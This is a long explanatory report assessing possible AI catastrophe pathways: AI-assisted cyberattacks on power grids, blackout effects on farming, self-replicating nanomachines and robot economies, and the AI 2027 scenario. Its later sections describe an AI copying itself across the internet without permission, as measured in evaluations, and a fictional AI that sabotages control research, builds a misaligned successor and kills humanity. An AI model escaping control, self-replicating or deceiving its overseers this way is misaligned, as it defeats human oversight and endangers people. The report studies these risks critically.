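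The experts also had little evidence to work from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a score on these tests to success in a real attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses.

For the other eight scenarios, including both attacks on power companies, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the one scenario that both humans and the AI assessed, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The estimates for power companies may therefore be too low, and no panel of human experts has made its own estimates for comparison.

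### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the method works. Suppose ten groups each attack a power company once every five years, which makes two attempts a year. With AI, the groups together make three attempts a year and are slightly more likely to succeed at each step.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of entering the company's network | 50% | 60% |
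| Chance of then reaching the control system | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then cutting off power | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of completing all three steps | 5% | 9% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $135 million |

AI multiplies the expected loss by 2.7, even though no step becomes more than 1.25 times as likely to succeed. Small improvements at several steps compound, making the whole attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and extra attempts multiply the expected loss by another 1.5.

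The example treats every number as known. In practice, an expert might think that an attack would most likely cost $500 million but could cost as little as $100 million or as much as $3 billion. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The average here is $850 million because the highest value is far above the most likely one. The expected loss without AI rises from $50 million to $85 million a year.

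To combine the uncertainty in all the numbers, the researchers run many simulations with randomly chosen inputs (a *Monte Carlo simulation*), as Righetti did. In each round, the computer picks one expert and draws every value from the ranges that expert considers plausible, so the results account for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one number may be pessimistic about the others too.

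The models estimate a range of expected yearly losses in dollars, which the researchers compare with the expected loss without AI. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI available in late 2025 than without AI. For the larger power company, the simulated experts estimated that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to solve all the test tasks probably could.

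The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Narrower ranges leave out some of the very high values, which lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

They also assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI models, and they do not model how defenders might respond. They acknowledge that their method captures rare, extreme losses poorly, and a catastrophe would be such a loss.

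Both power company scenarios fall short of a catastrophe. In both, the attackers limit the damage to avoid full-scale retaliation. In the smaller one, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, about a million customers lose power, and demand falls by 3 to 5 gigawatts. That drop is roughly a thousandth of the world's average electricity use of about 3,500 gigawatts.

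### How long real blackouts have lasted

Past blackouts give some indication of how much disruption an attack could cause. The two best-documented cyberattacks on a power grid both took place in Ukraine, and the blackouts they caused were much smaller and shorter than the largest accidental ones.

| Blackout | Cause | People affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
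| Kyiv, 2016 | Cyberattack | Part of the city | About 1 hour |
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | Power lines touching trees, and a software fault | About 50 million | Up to 2 days for most, longer for some |
| Northern and eastern India, 2012 | Overloaded lines | More than 600 million | About a day |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | 3.3 million | Up to 11 months |

The Indian blackout spread across a very large area, but most of the equipment still worked and engineers could restart it. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, workers drove to the substations and restored power by hand. In Puerto Rico, the hurricane knocked down much of the grid, so crews had to rebuild it.

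A blackout lasts much longer if it involves widespread physical damage. Large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). If many failed at once, the wait could be longer, because the factories that make them need electricity too.

Puerto Rico also gives some idea of how many people die when power is out for months. A study commissioned by its government estimated 2,975 additional deaths in the six months after the hurricane, or about one for every 1,100 people. That figure includes deaths from other effects of the storm. But Puerto Rico could bring in food, fuel, generators and repair crews from places that still had electricity, which would be impossible in a global blackout.

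Attackers can also disrupt supplies without taking control of machinery. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and many filling stations ran dry before it restarted about five days later.

### Farming without electricity

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled the last part of the chain, the effect of a global loss of electricity on harvests. Several of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that looks for ways to feed people after a global catastrophe. The team assumes that power grids have failed worldwide. The cause could be a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so deadly that workers stop maintaining the grids.

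In the first year, farmers would use what remains in storage. The researchers estimate the world would have 147 million tons of diesel above ground, and farming uses the equivalent of about 111 million tons of oil a year. Tractors could run for roughly 16 months if farmers got all the diesel. Fertiliser would run short much sooner, because the surplus of nitrogen is only about 12% of what farmers apply in a year. The researchers found no comparable figure for pesticides and assumed about the same share would be left. Irrigation that depends on powered pumps would stop immediately.

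From the second year, farmers have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides. People have eaten most of the livestock but kept the cattle they need to pull ploughs. The researchers assume one animal for every 5 hectares, and its manure would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Today, farmers apply an average of nearly 80 kilograms of fertiliser nitrogen per hectare of cropland worldwide.

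To estimate the effect on yields, Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into small squares and compared places that use different amounts of each input. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(yield) = a + b × nitrogen + c × pesticides + d × irrigation + e × machinery + terms for climate and soil

Because the left side is a logarithm, losing an input reduces the yield by a percentage, and the effects of losing several inputs multiply. The researchers calculated the values of a to e, and the climate and soil terms, from 80% of the data for each crop and tested the model on the rest. They then reduced the inputs to the levels expected after the disaster.

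| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do relatively well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. They reach 75% in parts of Central Europe and average about 26% in Africa. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, a separate study of sudden cuts in farm supplies, also found that the most productive regions would have the largest losses.

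The model has some clear weaknesses. In its results, rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, probably because the data are poor. It overestimates yields where they are already low, so it may understate the losses there. It also compares places that have farmed in different ways for years, but a farmer who suddenly lost a tractor might do much worse than one who had always used oxen.

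Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger. They had no suitable data on seeds, for example, and most corn farmers buy hybrid seed from large companies instead of saving their own. An earlier study estimated that yields would fall by about 60%, to pre-industrial levels.

As in a nuclear winter, people could make up for some of the loss by eating crops that now go to animals. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops. If losses of 35% to 48% are typical of all crops, 52% to 65% of the calories would remain, roughly as much as people now eat directly. In principle, most people could survive on that if the food reached everyone.

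Getting food to everyone may be harder than growing it. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people can still distribute food and farm supplies to some extent, though most international trade stops. World food reserves last only 4 to 7 months, and a city whose water pumps have stopped could be in serious trouble within days. Crop yields are therefore a poor guide to how many people would die before the next harvest.

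### From a regional blackout to a global one

The risk models for cyberattacks stop at a regional outage, but the crop model assumes a worldwide one. Neither Murray and colleagues nor Moersdorf and colleagues model how a blackout would spread that far or how long it would last.

If a million American electricity customers, or about 2.5 million people, lost power for three days, that would be 7.5 million person-days without electricity. If 8 billion people lost it for a year, the total would be about 2.9 trillion person-days, nearly 400,000 times as many.

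An attacker could not close this gap just by repeating a regional attack. If a global blackout required 100 successful attacks, and each independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 1 in 38,000. The attacks would probably not be independent, since many power companies use the same equipment and software, and one flaw could expose them all. An AI could also run many copies of itself to attack many companies at the same time. But companies that survived the first attacks could disconnect their systems or switch to manual control.

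The attacker would also have to keep the power off for more than a year to produce the larger crop losses. In Ukraine, engineers restored power within hours. An attack would have to prevent such repairs worldwide or damage a lot of equipment that is slow to replace. Combining a cyberattack with a pandemic could make repairs much slower, because fewer people would be available to do them.

The method used by Murray and colleagues would need major changes to cover an attack that causes a global blackout. It takes how often an attack happens without AI and estimates how much AI would multiply that rate. Nobody has ever caused a global blackout, so the rate is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. The researchers acknowledge this problem with new kinds of attack and say they would need a different approach.

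RAND listed being able to keep operating among the things an AI acting on its own would need, and a global blackout would make that harder. Most data centres would shut down once their backup generators ran out of fuel, unless the AI had secured a separate power supply.

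## Self-replicating machines and an AI economy without people

If an AI outlived the people who run its power stations, it would need machines to do their work, and it might start with very few. Machines that build copies of themselves could turn a few into billions. Some accounts of AI catastrophe involve microscopic machines that feed on living matter, and others involve ordinary factories that robots run and expand. Both depend on doubling:

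final amount = starting amount × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and some kinds divide every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of one bacterium would outweigh the Earth after about 132 doublings, or 44 hours. This never happens because bacteria run out of food, poison themselves with their waste or get eaten. The calculation assumes that nothing stops the growth. To test a claim about self-copying machines, researchers have to work out what would stop them, such as a shortage of energy or raw materials, a build-up of waste heat, or a part the machines can't make for themselves.

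### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *molecular assemblers*, machines smaller than a cell that would build things by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. An assembler could build a huge range of products, including copies of itself. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria of this kind might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This outcome became known as *grey goo*.

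Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men, published in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News.

Smalley first objected that a machine that places single atoms would need several "fingers" to control each atom and its neighbours. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bound together during a reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in living cells, already work without fingers.

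Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water. Living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked in water would have the same limits, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody knew.

Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms would replace the liquid. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, which causes many unwanted reactions. A machine that controlled which molecules met, and at what angle, could prevent most of these reactions. Drexler had calculated that, with suitable molecules, such a machine could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

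Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction but seldom the desired one, because the desired reaction requires many atoms around the site to move in the right way at once. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short. He argued that a tool that could control reactions better would have to resemble an enzyme, and so would need a liquid to work in.

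By the end, the two men mainly disagreed about how many reactions a machine could control, and how reliably. Reliability matters because a self-copying machine has many parts. If an assembler contained 70 million atoms and misplaced one in a million, every copy would have about 70 defects.

No experiment has settled whether machines could build things atom by atom, as Eric Drexler proposed. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull single atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back, so mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds in at least some cases. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes a new method for placing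 carbon atoms very precisely, but calls Drexler's vision "far from reality".

The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, argued that no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The statistician Cosma Shalizi once expected assemblers to transform the world but later changed his mind. In a July 2026 update to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that even people inspired by Drexler ended up using methods that are wet, random and chemical. Their experience suggests the biological route is easier, but it does not prove the mechanical one is impossible.

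### How fast could replicators consume the living world?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed that assemblers could work and calculated how fast they could convert all life on Earth into copies of themselves.

Robert Freitas put the mass of all living things at 5 trillion tons. About 23% of that is carbon, the main material for the self-replicating machines, so they could reach a total mass of about 1.2 trillion tons. He estimated that the simplest machine able to turn living matter into copies of itself would contain 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to make each copy. Going from one machine to 1.2 trillion tons takes 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

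Freitas then looked for limits that would slow this down. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to spread around the world, but releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours. Some designs need much more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design might avoid the problem.

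The limit he considered most restrictive was waste heat. Breaking and forming chemical bonds releases heat, and the Earth can lose extra heat to space only by getting warmer. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling would have to take to keep the planet below a chosen temperature:

shortest time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates − sunlight it absorbs)

In this simple model, an Earth 4 °C warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more, roughly 500 times the rate at which people now use energy. Freitas assumed that the machines would release 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram, or 5 × 10^23 joules in total. At 10^16 watts, radiating that heat would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which he rounds to 20.

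| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kilogram | At 10 MJ per kilogram | At 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The answer depends heavily on the energy figure. Freitas chose 100 MJ because Drexler had estimated it for designs that don't try to save energy. Plants release about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Freitas doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than enzymes that had evolved over billions of years. But Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, and at that level heat would give almost no warning.

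The 20-month estimate is probably too long even at 100 MJ per kilogram, because Freitas applied that figure to all living matter, though less than a quarter of it could become machinery. He also calculates that burning all living matter would release only about 10^23 joules, which the planet could lose as heat in 10^7 seconds, or about four months, at 10^16 watts.

Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Freitas left out greenhouse gases and assumed the Earth's surface radiates heat almost perfectly, which both let the machines work faster for a given amount of warming. People would also notice the machines well before the planet had warmed by 4 °C. 10^16 watts is about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and satellites can track changes of less than 1 watt per square metre.

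Replicators could make their heat harder to detect by working slowly. If they took ten years to consume the world's plants and animals, they would add only about 0.6 watts per square metre, but a tenth of those plants and animals would disappear each year. New growth could replace what the replicators consumed if they stayed below a threshold that Freitas estimates at somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

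Waste heat gives much less protection against what Freitas calls "grey dust", airborne machines that would run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. They could kill plants without consuming them, by blocking the light. He calculated that they could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If they started evenly spread, they would dim the sun by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond.

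Such machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, since air contains very little of anything else they could use. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the computer scientist Hal Finney doubted that anyone could build one, because most large designs needed other elements. Freitas agreed that it would be very difficult.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario early enough to stop it. His arguments for detection are much stronger than his arguments for defence. To clear the air of grey dust, he proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots from each of a million sites, with nets that would together cover the Earth. Like the dust itself, these nanorobots are beyond current engineering. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle acknowledge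 that defences would take significant effort to develop. They also report that Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought a global shield of this kind would be too dangerous to use.

Runaway replicators seem unlikely to arise by accident. Freitas thought that building replicators able to eat all kinds of living matter would take long and deliberate work. Drexler's 2003 letters describe desktop factories with no roaming machines. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the American charity evaluator GiveWell also concludes that someone would have to design grey goo on purpose, and is highly uncertain whether anyone could.

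### What living cells prove

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. They expect such an AI to find methods that people can't predict, so their argument doesn't depend on any one weapon. They treat living cells as evidence that tiny self-copying factories are physically possible, and think a superintelligence could design better ones. Their argument doesn't require nanotechnology at the start, though. In the fictional story they use to illustrate it, the AI first weakens humanity with an engineered virus and develops its most advanced technology later.

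Cells prove that self-copying machines can exist. Algae, for example, use sunlight to make more algae from air, water and a few minerals. But cells don't prove that grey goo is possible. Even the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves in ideal conditions, and each kind can digest only certain foods. No bacterium has evolved the ability to eat everything, despite billions of years of evolution.

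The most serious physical criticism of dry nanotechnology concerns heat and stickiness. In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that engineers can't simply shrink gears and levers to the size of molecules, because at that scale surfaces cling together and thermal motion constantly shakes every part. Cells use floppy molecules that exploit the shaking, while Drexler's machines would need parts stiff enough to resist it. Freitas gives the example of a sensor 10 nanometres across that measures a very small force. It would be wrong 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% at about 230 °C and 16% at about 730 °C. Replicators that copied themselves quickly would heat up and make more mistakes.

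If replicators have to resemble cells, the danger looks more like an engineered organism than grey goo. Mirror bacteria, for example, would use familiar chemistry, with mirror images of molecules that already work. The case that such organisms are physically possible is stronger than the case for grey goo, but they would still face the limits of living things, such as the need for water and nutrients.

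People also disagree about how much a superintelligence would need to experiment. The AI system AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins in minutes, which suggests that software can replace a lot of laboratory work. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and no similar collection exists for the reactions inside an assembler. An AI could calculate some of these reactions from quantum theory, but exact calculations require enormous computing power as the number of atoms grows. A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than people do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

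Past forecasts have been too optimistic. According to the online essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive in 30 years. According to *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* gives a "wild guess" of 1–2% that advanced nanotechnology would arrive within a couple of decades without transformative AI. That estimate doesn't cover the scenario that concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, in which such AI exists.

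### Robots that build robots

A robot-run economy needs no new chemistry, because people already know how to build mines, steelworks and robots. The scenario AI 2027 includes such an economy. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Machines could then build more machines without more human workers.

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast AI could expand industrial production. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They think microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

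No large economy has come close to doubling in a year. China took about six years to double its electricity generation in the early 2000s, while it was industrialising extremely quickly. American industrial production roughly doubled between 1939 and 1943. These cases are an imperfect guide to how fast a robot-run economy could grow, because both countries had to find and train workers, and people consumed much of what the countries produced. Robots would not need wages, and a robot-run economy could put nearly all its output into building more factories.

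Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up with practice. They use *Wright's law*, the observation that the cost of making something tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the first doubling of robot factories took 12 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before. The tenth would take 1.6 months, and all ten would take about four and a half years, instead of ten years if every doubling took 12 months. If the pattern never stopped, there would be infinitely many doublings within five years, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to end it.

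For their fastest estimates, Davidson and Hadshar compare machines with living things, some of which double in days. A commenter on their essay objected that evolution did not necessarily find the fastest possible design, so biology can't set an upper limit. David Manheim argued that the essay may underestimate how much AI could improve the work of human labourers, since the best workers may be many times more productive than average. Both criticisms imply that growth could be faster than the essay suggests. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set.

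Energy use would eventually reach a heat limit similar to the one Freitas found. According to the IPCC figures used to check RAND's greenhouse gas scenario, an extra 3.9 watts per square metre would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Waste heat would reach that level if energy use rose to about 100 times today's level, which takes fewer than seven doublings. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. An AI that did not care about people might also tolerate a much hotter planet, although computers are harder to cool in hot air.

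### Where supply chains bind

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière examine the early stage of this process in more detail. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because the base was so small. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature business, was doubling about every eight years.

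They looked at past emergencies to see how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table converts their annual growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Annual growth during the surge | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
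| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.32 times | 30 months |

American tank production doubled in less than a year because the United States converted car plants and took steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy. An economy that doubled as a whole would have nowhere to take them from. It would also have to double its mines, power stations and machine-tool factories, and the slowest of these would determine how long the doubling took.

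The scarcest robot parts now are precision *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current output would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year if they got every one. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

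Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to overcome the shortage, because reducers don't require the clean rooms that chips do. Building a new factory would typically take 6 to 9 months in China at the fastest, and more than two years in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would be about one new robot annually for every 360 workers in the world.

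Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers manage the expansion and people build the robots. They left out robots that build robots, though they expect such robots to speed up production after the first few waves. The report is good evidence that an AI could not get a large robot workforce overnight, but it provides little evidence about how fast the workforce could grow once robots ran the factories.

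Self-copying machines also wear out or get damaged, and owners may assign them to other work, as Freitas and Merkle note. If robots lasted five years and their number doubled every year, replacing worn-out robots would take only a small share of production. If doubling took ten years instead, most new robots would be replacements.

### Power, chips and repairs

Whether an AI could meet RAND's requirement to keep operating without human maintainers depends partly on how long its hardware would last. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 AI chips, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory interrupted it 72 times. At that rate, if each fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and about half would still have worked after seven years.

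Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the chips might last longer, but the rest of the data centre might not. Cooling pumps, power supplies and network equipment also fail, and a gas-fired power station needs a steady supply of fuel. An AI with solar panels and a stock of spare parts could perhaps run for years without people, but it would still need to replace its chips eventually.

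Chips are probably the hardest part of an industrial economy to copy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and depends on thousands of suppliers. An AI could use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make but do less work for the same electricity. It might also take over existing chip factories while people still ran them, and gradually replace the workers with robots.

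A self-copying system's *closure* is the share of its own parts that it can make. A 1980 NASA study in which Freitas took part designed a Moon factory with about 100 tons of equipment that would copy itself in a year. The engineers expected it to make 90% to 96% of its own mass and to import the rest, including electronics, from Earth. At 96%, each copy would need 4 tons of imports, and after ten doublings the 1,023 new factories would need about 4,100 tons in total. Even a factory with very high closure would therefore stop multiplying if people on Earth stopped sending parts.

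Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industrial economy could be. Today's supply chains involve hundreds of millions of workers, but they provide food, clothes and holidays as well as chips. An AI would need only the parts of the economy that support machines. Engineers could estimate the minimum size better by tracing everything that goes into a chip factory, including the machines that make its tools. Until someone does this, estimates of how many robots an AI would need to do without people are largely guesses.

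### Copying software

An AI can copy its software far faster than anyone can build a chip. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for tasks an AI would need to complete to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

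These were simplified tasks in controlled conditions, often with imitation banks and cloud providers. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had found no evidence of them trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Models have improved considerably since then, so the scores are probably out of date.

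The tests measure separate skills, and the UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passed them all could copy itself from start to finish. An average score can also hide a weak step. If a model succeeded 90% of the time at each of two early steps, 40% at the third and 20% at the last, its average score would be 60%, but it would complete all four steps only about 6% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2). If it could try 50 times without anyone stopping it, it would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, so the result in practice would depend heavily on how quickly people noticed the failures.

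A successful copy would also need a computer to run on. Suppose each copy needed eight AI chips, the world had 10 million suitable chips, and the AI could take control of all of them. If the number of copies doubled every hour, they would be using every chip in about 20 hours. After that, the number of copies could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

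## Written scenarios and crisis exercises about loss of control

Nobody has ever lost control of an AI that could run a power station or a robot factory, so researchers have no past cases to calibrate a model against. Many work with scenarios instead. Writing a scenario can reveal a missing step, because a writer who has to account for every month of an AI takeover must explain, for example, where the AI gets its electricity. It can also show which decisions would matter most and what warning signs people might see first.

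Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast because detail makes a story feel more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true.

Scenarios about loss of control take several forms. A *narrative* follows one course of events from beginning to end. In a *crisis exercise*, people play officials who must respond to part of such a story, while observers note what they decide and what they lack. A *pathway diagram* reduces the story to boxes joined by arrows, so that each link is easier to examine separately.

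### Writing AI 2027

The best-known narrative is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over most of the company's programming in early 2027 and then speeds up its research. China steals a copy of the AI, and the two countries race each other. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI.

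The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, but a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to carry on. The AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, directs the building of a robot economy, and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers switch to an AI whose reasoning they can read, and humanity survives.

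*AI 2027* is a scenario whose writers started from the present, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started again many times. According to the online edition, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research, and the writers warn that their forecast is much less grounded from then on. In the story, it takes about a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats people at everything. The writers thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

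Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained which parts they considered likely in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. They tried to write down what they thought most probable on the biggest questions, such as when superhuman AI arrives, whether it shares human goals and how far governments get involved. They also had to fill in many details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals of the AI in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team had no numerical model of whether developers would succeed in giving an AI the right goals. They worked out the AI's goals at a whiteboard, and before they started, most of them already expected developers to fail.

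Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic either, because it would have left out surprises that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. Lifland imagines a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Over five years, it has an 84% chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97^60).

A long narrative is also hard to revise. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its competitors, so they gave OpenBrain a clear lead. The real companies were closer together by publication, but the team kept OpenBrain's lead because changing it would have affected everything that followed. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely.

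The team also tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe. They gave up because they could not think of realistic political decisions that would allow it. Other writers might manage it, but the attempt showed that the outcome could depend on whether rival governments would accept a long delay.

### Grading the forecasts

The team attached dates and numbers to many of its predictions so that people could check them. For example, it forecast that coding agents in mid-2025 would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best published scores that summer were about 75%. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace it had expected. It later raised that estimate.

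At 65% of the predicted pace, the 33 months from publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. This calculation is too simple, because the team expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI did most of the research, and nobody can check that part of the forecast yet. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

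The grades are good evidence that the team understands trends in AI, even if it overestimated their speed. They provide almost no evidence about the scenario's takeover in 2030, because the team did not reach it by extending trends.

### The physical part of the story

The steps that an engineer or a biologist could check mostly come late in the race ending, and the team supports them very unevenly.

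| Step in the race ending | Support that the team offers |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain gets enough computing power | A separate forecast of chips, spending and electricity |
| AI becomes superintelligent within about a year | A separate forecast, with a wide range |
| The AI has its own goals and passes them on | A list of possible goals, from which the team chose one |
| Robots build an economy that doubles in about a year | An appendix on doubling times |
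| Biological weapons infect almost everyone unnoticed | None |
| Drones kill the survivors | None, apart from the large number of robots |

In the scenario, the United States and China open special zones with few regulations in 2028. The AI designs factories there and uses phones and glasses to tell human workers how to build them. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought plausible by the end of 2030.

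The comparison is rough, because the robots in the story need not be humanoid and a superintelligence directs the work. But going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to a million a month would require factories to double their output about every four and a half months for more than three years. That is slightly faster than American synthetic rubber production grew in the Second World War, the fastest increase in Denain and Rivière's data. The forecast therefore depends on a superintelligence managing factories much better than anyone did in 1942.

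The scenario describes the killing in a single paragraph. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons, which infect almost everyone without causing symptoms until the AI triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who are left in bunkers and submarines. The team gives no reason to think that a disease could spread so widely without anyone noticing.

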